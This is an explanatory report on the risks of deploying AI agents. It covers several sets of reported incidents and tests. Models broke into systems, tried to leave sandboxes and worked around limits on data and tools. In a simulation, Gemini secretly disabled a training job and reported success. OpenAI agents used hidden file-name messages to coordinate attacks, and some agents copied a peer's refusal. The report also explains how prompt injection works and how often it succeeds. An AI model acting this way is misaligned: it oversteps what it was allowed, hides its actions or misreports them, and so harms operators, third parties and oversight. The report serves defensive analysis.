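The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can make a model more dangerous. It doesn't establish that such training caused the real incidents, because the researchers used a concentrated dose of bad environments. Anthropic's normal training does include such environments, and in an April review the company flagged more than 10% of them for various problems. But it found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during training. Another possible contributor is that many training environments really are simulations, so an unsure model may be inclined to assume it is in one.

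### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

Cyber-security tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because the model is told to attack something and rewarded for persistence, and the tests run many thousands of times, in these cases without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. These incidents therefore don't show that an accounting firm's agent, for example, has a one in five chance of attacking third parties.

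The underlying tendency to push past obstacles is harder to treat as specific to cyber-security. Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs. Anthropic designed the tasks to have no legitimate solution, so the percentage can't be applied to everyday work, where most tasks have one.

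The October 2026 report that disclosed the police tip describes real cases in which Claude, besides submitting sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. But they are closer to what a business might ask of an agent. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, writes that the agents had been looking for resources online, and that Anthropic considers its alignment training (training meant to make models behave as intended) still insufficient for search and computer use.

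Such behaviour appears rare per action. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring flagged attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were independent, a run of 1,000 outputs would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. But the attempts probably cluster in tasks where something blocks the agent, so an operator who gives an agent only solvable tasks should see fewer.

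### Aims that nobody gave

In all these incidents, the models were trying to complete the task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign of any other goal in its four cases. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model probably had no dangerous, coherent goals, but described it as willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

Most of the evidence that agents act on aims of their own comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as research agents. The laboratory team had decided to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent's earlier objections had been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it made the training job do nothing, reported success and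 admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. Several others often changed or halted the work without permission but told the team.

The researchers were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario to provoke some of the models, including Gemini, which remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The scenario also included a history in which the agent had already objected to the project, so the aim did not come entirely from the model. The results show that a model can put such an objection above its instructions and hide that it is doing so, but they do not show how often this would happen in real work. For most operators, an agent that tries too hard to finish its task is the better-documented danger.

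### When agents stop or ask

Models sometimes limit themselves, and some newer ones do so more reliably. When Anthropic replayed a key decision from each of its three original incidents, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 75% to 85% of the time. Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of replays of its own incident. Claude Opus 5 always declined in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never in the internal research model's.

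Anthropic also ran new simulations from the beginning. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the share in which they tried to leave the sandbox during ordinary technical tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
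| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have become much less common, but there is no such trend for severely harmful actions, where Mythos 5 is an outlier and Opus 4.6 did better than the newer Opus 5. The absolute rates of harmful actions are probably inflated, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An operator can't be sure that they would be as accurate in recognising a live system.

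An agent that is unsure can also ask for clarification. Claude Code tends to ask more often on harder tasks, which is encouraging, but developers can train a model to ask less. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The second was trained without those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. It has not isolated the effect of penalising questions.

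Giving an agent an acceptable way to fail can also help. In one experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

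## What access to other systems adds

An agent's bad decisions do damage only through the systems it can reach. Mythos 5 could publish its malicious package because the test machine had a working internet connection, and in a sealed environment the same decision would have affected nobody outside.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company connects an agent to its inbox and accounting software and asks it to pay suppliers' invoices as they fall due. An invoice then arrives with a note saying the supplier has changed banks.

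The agent first reads the email and the attachment, and may look at the supplier's website. Anyone who knows the company's email address can get text to the agent this way. People who use a drafting tool usually choose the material themselves, and often have at least glanced at it before pasting it in.

Next, the agent decides what the note means. If it concludes that the new bank details are genuine, it uses that conclusion directly in its next step. A drafting tool might reach the same conclusion but would put it in a summary, and the clerk who read the summary could phone the supplier.

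The agent then logs in to the accounting software with a credential the company has stored for it, such as a password or access key. The software checks that the credential is valid and perhaps that the amount is below a limit. It has no information about why the agent is making the payment. A drafting tool has no credential, so the clerk would have to log in and make the payment.

Finally, the money leaves the account. With a drafting tool, there would still be nothing but text in a window.

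Ordinary accounting software can also make payments, but an agent may use the same access in ways nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent respond when, while processing invoices, they find that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional software stops because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps it to process invoices, and try to pay. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract.

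### Permissions set the worst case

An agent's permissions may let it do far more than its task requires. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Suppose the invoice agent normally pays out $20,000 a week, but its credential allows transfers of up to $50,000 each, with no daily cap, from an account that holds $2 million. Its maximum completed effect is the loss of all $2 million in 40 transfers. Better instructions make that loss less likely but don't reduce the amount the agent could lose. A daily cap of $25,000 would reduce it, whether the cause is a misread invoice, a reckless decision or a fraudster's email.

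Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three internal cases in which Claude strayed far from a modest task. In the first, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account. In the second, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and it queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked all three actions, which otherwise only the limits of Claude's permissions could have prevented.

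Approving an agent's final action doesn't control what the agent does beforehand. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they are sent. By then the agent has already read sensitive records, and it may be able to disclose them another way, such as in a web request. An agent with broad read access and an internet connection can therefore pose a disclosure risk even if its only task is drafting.

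### How permissions pile up

Agents often inherit a person's access, which can give them powers that companies rarely decide to grant, such as the ability to empty an account. An agent on an employee's computer typically runs under the employee's user account, with the same files and logged-in browser, as Willison found when Claude Code opened a window in his browser. The employee may have collected that access over years of different projects and use only a fraction of it in a given week.

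Programmers often leave credentials in configuration files so that scripts can run without asking for a password, and an agent that can read those files can use the credentials. OpenAI advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials. Stopping an agent may not end that access, because another service may still hold a valid credential that the agent passed to it.

Connected services extend an agent's reach further. If an agent can change a file that a second program trusts, it may be able to use that program's permissions as well as its own. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that has one tool for reading customer records and another for sending messages could leak the records. A software update may also give a read-only connection the ability to change data, without anyone at the company having decided to allow that.

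Some permissions are also broader than they look. Many users of Claude Code's command-line version write rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic found in June 2026 that only 5% of active users allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python. In practice, the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

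### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone tries to make the agent work for them instead of its user by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads.

This is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the web page begins and train the model to give it less authority, but the model still predicts each token from all the preceding text and has no separate mechanism that executes instructions but not data.

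David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field such as the name box of a web form and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data internally, and David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix. He describes models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf.

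David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, where one applicant has hidden a line of text telling the model to approve the application. The line can also fool a tool that only drafts recommendations, although the recruiter may notice that the candidate is weak. If an agent can also read other applicants' files and send email, the applicant could use the hidden line to get much more than an interview, such as copies of those files. For a system with tools, David C advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

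An attacker can also make the agent hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack AI agents. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks complete to the user. A log of the agent's tool calls would show what happened, but few people read such logs for a routine request.

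Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, and later ones have mostly improved.

### An attack on a working agent

Cline, a company that makes an AI programming agent, lost control of a publishing key because of an agent that did only clerical work. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up this Claude-based agent in December 2025 to sort issues, the problem reports that people submit on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. Its GitHub permissions looked modest because it could read the company's code and write on issues but not change the code.

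However, the agent's process shared a store of temporary files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases, and the release process had access to the keys for publishing software. Someone who hijacked the agent through the text of an issue could therefore reach the keys. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active.

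On 17 February, an outsider used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, attributes the theft of the key to an instruction planted in an issue title and reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours and found no stolen user data. It also found no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program.

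The damage was small because the outsider chose a fairly harmless addition. The agent's task was to sort issues, but at worst it could have let the outsider release arbitrary software to Cline's users. Anyone who looked only at the task, or only at the agent's GitHub permissions, would have missed this risk. Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using long-lived npm keys.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

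*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together put an agent at risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send them the private data. If any one of the three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails.

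An email assistant can, by default, receive messages from strangers, read the whole inbox, and send replies. Information can also leave through less obvious channels, since merely loading an image from a web address can pass information to whoever runs that address. Willison points out that vendors can close such channels in their own products, but not in a combination of tools a user has assembled from different sources.

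Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. The table applies the rule to Meta's example of an email assistant.

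| Property removed | Change to the email assistant | Effect on a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from trusted senders | The instruction never reaches the agent |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without the real inbox | The agent has nothing worth stealing |
| External actions | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each message first | The agent can't send the data to the attacker |

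Each version gives up something useful. An assistant without access to an inbox is little help, and one that ignores strangers will miss new customers. If a person checks every message, the company is largely using a drafting tool again. Meta also allows an agent to switch between versions during a session. For example, it can research on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

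Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. A planted instruction to delete a database therefore falls under the rule even if no data leaves the company. But an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. The model that submitted the Philadelphia tip read arbitrary web pages and could send forms, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it held private data, so it apparently complied with the Rule of Two. Nobody had hijacked it, and Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes.

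Applying the rule also depends on knowing what an agent can reach. A developer who listed the official permissions of Cline's issue-sorting agent might well have counted only two properties, untrustworthy input and external actions, and missed the third, which came from the shared file store. The rule is most useful for rejecting bad designs early. It complements least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) but can't replace it.

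### How often attacks succeed

If models could recognise planted instructions every time, the trifecta would matter much less. The strongest evidence that they are getting close is a July 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned and published. Trajectory Labs ran programming agents through 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

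Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in auto mode, where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. None of the 720 attempts against any of these models succeeded. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with Codex's own automatic review, 42 of 720 attacks succeeded (5.83%). With full access and no review, 137 of 720 succeeded (19.03%).

Even without auto mode, attackers succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if this average covers the same three models. The result is therefore much more informative about the models than about how much auto mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

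There are several reasons not to treat zero as the true rate:

- Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. An attacker who developed attacks against the current models would probably do better.
- The test used the same purpose-built browser connection for both companies' agents, so it left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser products. Those might have improved either company's results.
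- OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.
- Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that, by Rehberger's count, worked about 80% of the time. The attacker's code ran even though the model never followed planted instructions, so the attack was not a classic prompt injection.

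*FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, also gives less reassuring results. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on real ones. Attackers succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are two to four percentage points, so the last two results are hard to tell apart. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that the problem persists, and it ran the models at medium reasoning effort, whereas the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test ran at high effort. Even so, Opus 5 went from zero successful attacks in the Trajectory Labs test to 10.0% in *FrontierBreach*.

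The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol vary just as widely. Attackers succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They succeeded 19.03% of the time in the Trajectory Labs test with full access and 33.3% of the time in PromptArmor's test. Each rate describes the specific attacks and set-up tested, so no single number measures how safe a model is.

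Newer models seem to be improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and PromptArmor's results support this. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind.

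### From test results to daily traffic

In these tests, every scenario contains an attack. In ordinary use, most pages contain none. The expected number of successful attacks is:

successful attacks = pages read × share of pages with an attack × success rate per attack

An agent that reads 5,000 outside pages a day reads about 1.8 million a year. The table shows the expected number of successful attacks per year for three hypothetical values of the share of pages that are hostile.

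| Share of pages with an attack | 0.1% success rate | 1% success rate | 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 18 | 183 |

The results in the table range from one successful attack in about 500 years to one every two days. If every page contained an attack, a success rate of 0.1% would mean five successes a day. Whether a small success rate is acceptable therefore depends heavily on what the agent reads. An agent that reads a few established reference sites is probably near the top of the table, while one that opens email from strangers could be much lower.

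Test attacks also differ from real ones. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the competition's success rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks that can't be adapted to the agent's response. Most real attacks are probably also cruder than the winning entries.

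Other differences make real use more dangerous. Someone who wants a particular company's data can email its agent directly instead of waiting for it to find a hostile page, and can try again if the first attempt fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, though failed attempts may leave traces that a watchful company can notice. The share of hostile pages can also rise quickly. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for attacking agents in this way. They will have more reason to use these tools as more agents gain access to money and data.

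### Is this different from ordinary software?

Companies connected their systems to each other long before they had agents, and limiting permissions is old advice. Someone with a stolen key to a payroll program can do as much damage as someone who hijacks an agent. Cline's case partly supports this objection. An ignored security report and a key left active by mistake would have been dangerous without any AI, and Cline notes that none of the individual techniques were new.

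An ordinary program uses only the permissions its code calls for. If a payroll script's key also allows it to delete accounts, that permission will go unused unless the script has a bug, or someone rewrites the script or steals the key. An agent can use any permission it has, in combinations nobody planned, so spare permissions that did no harm for years can become dangerous when a company replaces the script with an agent.

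Programmers know how to keep commands and data apart in ordinary software. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare once better defaults spread. With agents, companies can make prompt injection less likely and limit its consequences, but they can't yet rule it out.

The objection is strongest for an agent that reads only internal material and has one narrow tool. Such an agent is not very different from an ordinary program, and the usual security measures may well be enough. The objection is much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' messages while logged in as an employee. For that case, David C mentions a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company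 would let the stranger do.

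## Speed, many copies and agents that affect one another

A company that is happy with one agent can start a thousand more within minutes. Each copy has the same permissions as the original and is no more likely to make a mistake, but the company now faces risks it could not have seen by watching one agent.

### Rare faults become regular events

The compounding formula for steps also works for whole runs. If each run has an independent chance q of a serious fault:

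chance of at least one fault in N runs = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The expected number of faults is N × q, the number of runs multiplied by the chance of a fault in each. In Anthropic's July search of its cyber-security tests, six of 141,006 runs involved unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a person who did 20 tasks each working day would average nearly five years between faults. An operator with 10,000 runs a day would average one every two to three days, with a 35% chance of at least one on any given day and a 95% chance in any given week.

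| Runs per day | Average time between faults | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 years | 1.3% |
| 100 | 235 days | 12% |
| 1,000 | 24 days | 72% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 days | over 99.9% |

The rate is only an illustration, since ordinary office work differs greatly from a hacking exercise. Even if the six events were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 64,000 to one in 10,800, or from about one fault a week to one a day at 10,000 runs a day. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so they were probably not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

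Testing is unlikely to reveal such a fault. A pilot of 1,000 runs has only a 4% chance of encountering it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 23,500, the operator would need about 70,000 fault-free runs, or a week of full operation. Most operators will therefore first encounter their rarest faults in live use, and should make sure that they can notice and survive the first one.

If 500 clerks each did 20 tasks a day, they would produce as many faults as AI doing the same number of tasks at the same fault rate. But hiring 500 clerks takes a long time, and they would not all make the same mistake at the same time.

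### Copies that fail together

If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of making an error on a given day, independently of one another, they would make ten errors a day on average. The variance would be 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the standard deviation would be about three. They would make more than 20 errors on fewer than one day in 500.

Replacing them with 1,000 copies of an agent that either all err or all succeed, again with a 1% chance of error, keeps the average at ten errors a day but raises the variance to 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900. There are no errors on 99 days out of 100, and 1,000 errors on the other day.

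Real copies fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of n workers, and p is the chance that each one errs:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

| Correlation between errors | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 109 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 999 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect between two agents, but among 1,000 it makes the variance eleven times as large.

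The variance matters because the capacity to repair errors is limited. A team that can fix 20 errors a day would nearly always fix the people's mistakes the same day. If the copies did the work, the team would have nothing to fix for months and then face a 50-day backlog. Identical errors can be easier to correct, because someone who understands the first can often write a program to find and fix the rest. This works for wrong database entries, but not for emails that have already been sent.

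Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike copies can be. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models. Agents that one company deploys for one job, with the same model and instructions, will have less of that variety.

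### Different models make the same mistakes

An operator might hope to avoid this by using models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much that would help. They examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, looking at cases where two models were both wrong. If the models picked wrong answers at random, they would rarely pick the same one.

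| Data set | Models | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 13% | 42% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 33% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Buying the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less diversity than it appears to.

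These percentages overstate the problem in one respect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also agree on them more often than chance. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the probability that a second model errs when the first one does. Choosing an answer from a list is also very different from acting on a live system.

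In a more practical test from the same study, models ranked job applicants and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error, but an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low couldn't count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

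More recent work on panels of AI judges suggests the same thing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, gives its main result. If "effective votes" has its usual statistical meaning, nine votes are worth 9 / (1 + 8ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. Two effective votes would then imply a correlation of about 0.44.

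### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When a fault keeps repeating, the loss depends on how long it continues:

loss = wrong actions per minute × loss per wrong action × (minutes to discover + minutes to stop)

The American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, long before anyone used AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

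Knight's software split customers' stock orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function used a counter to determine when an order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved the counter without retesting the old code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending small orders because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

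The fault turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The loss averaged $10 million a minute, so delay was clearly very expensive, though the loss wouldn't have accumulated evenly because it depended on prices and on what Knight could get for the unwanted shares.

Knight could have discovered the problem before losing any money. From 8:01 that morning until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic halt at $2 million could have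 acted almost immediately, faster than any person watching a screen.

Stopping the software also took too long. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the software while it continued trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

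People have taken far longer to discover AI agents' errors. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, while it was collecting transcripts to share with METR (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

A long delay in finding an error multiplies the loss only if the agent keeps making it. The Philadelphia model submitted one tip and no more in the 72 days before Anthropic found it. An agent that let five errors a day through would have let through 360 in that time.

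### What carries over from fixed software

Knight's main failures could happen almost unchanged with agents. Staff received warnings that nobody was assigned to read, the company had a limit that had no effect, and a hurried repair spread the fault. An operator who replaces a model or edits the instructions for thousands of agents at once takes a risk similar to the one Knight's technicians took.

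Agents are usually much slower, however. In Anthropic's most closely studied test run, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions in at least ten hours, an average of no more than one every 20 seconds. It would take about 30,000 such agents to match Knight's 1,500 trades a second. But agents can write programs that act at machine speed. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

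Agents' errors are also less uniform. Knight's software repeated one mistake, and a simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have exposed it. An agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same mistake in 1,000 differently worded emails, and a rule against duplicates would catch none of them. The cause may also be harder to find. Knight could trace its loss to particular lines of code and a missed server, but an agent may behave differently each time someone replays the same situation.

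On the other hand, Knight's software could not have noticed that 4 million trades were too many for 212 orders. An agent might notice, and stop or ask for help. This is an advantage, but an operator can't rely on it, because Anthropic's models stopped inconsistently when researchers replayed their incidents. An agent may also work around the control meant to stop it, which Knight's software could not do.

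### When one agent gives work to another

So far, the copies have worked side by side. When agents exchange messages or share resources, a group can fail even if each agent does roughly what it was built to do. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways this can happen:

- Miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way.
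- Conflict, where agents have incompatible goals.
- Collusion, where agents cooperate in a way that people don't want.

They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, among them network effects, destabilising dynamics and problems of commitment and trust.

Delegation between agents creates a problem even without bad intentions. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a summary of late payments. The agent asks a second agent to collect the data, and the second asks a third, which has access to the customer database, to export a table. The table includes bank details, and the third agent can't tell whether the manager wanted them to leave the database. The log may record every message accurately but contain no authorisation of the export by a person.

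Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Agents of Chaos* that agents easily confused who was entitled to instruct them. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and Discord chat access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and attackers could exploit their weak identity checks by posing as someone else. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

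The study found eleven notable cases of failure but doesn't measure how often they happen, since it aimed to find weaknesses and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. It also reports several unsuccessful attempts to make the agents fail, including one where an agent refused to help fake an email. The agents were less independent than their design allowed, as people started most of their actions and the agents kept asking for instructions even after being told to work alone. An agent left running for months in a company would have more opportunities to fail, though probably fewer people trying to break it.

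Splitting up a task can also hide its purpose. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. An automated check that examines one agent at a time is unlikely to recognise such a plan, because no agent's record contains all of it.

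One remedy is to attach a verifiable identity and a record of authorisation to every request. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents, but say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

### Agents that follow their peers

In July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and cooperated in a way that nobody had planned. According to Anderson, OpenAI's researchers revealed in August that the agents had used file names in a compromised internal system as a hidden message board, where they shared ways of breaking into systems. One agent justified continuing the attack partly by noting that other agents were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

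Anderson reports that OpenAI trained its agents to work under other agents, and considers this an important reason why they deferred to one another. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers may have encouraged bad behaviour more than they caused it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests, which makes it less surprising that it took so long to notice the board.

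In the British tests of Mythos 5, agents similarly used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that those agents had created. The formula for rare faults assumes that runs are independent, but these runs affected one another. One fault can make the next more likely, so faults may arrive in bursts even if they are rare on average.

Agents can copy a peer's refusal to work as well as its misconduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a group of agents that shared a notebook while looking for training data that could make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably miss. According to ITHome's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), one agent wrote in the notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. The others read this and refused to continue too. A human supervisor discovered the refusal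 after three days, when the work was going more slowly than expected.

Many people would sympathise with the agent's objection, and the refusal did little harm. Anthropic still called the episode worrying because the same pattern could cause more serious problems if it spread. A single note changed what the whole group did, and the operator noticed only because output dropped. If the note had contained a bad idea that made the work go faster, the operator would not have had that clue.

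### Errors passed on as facts

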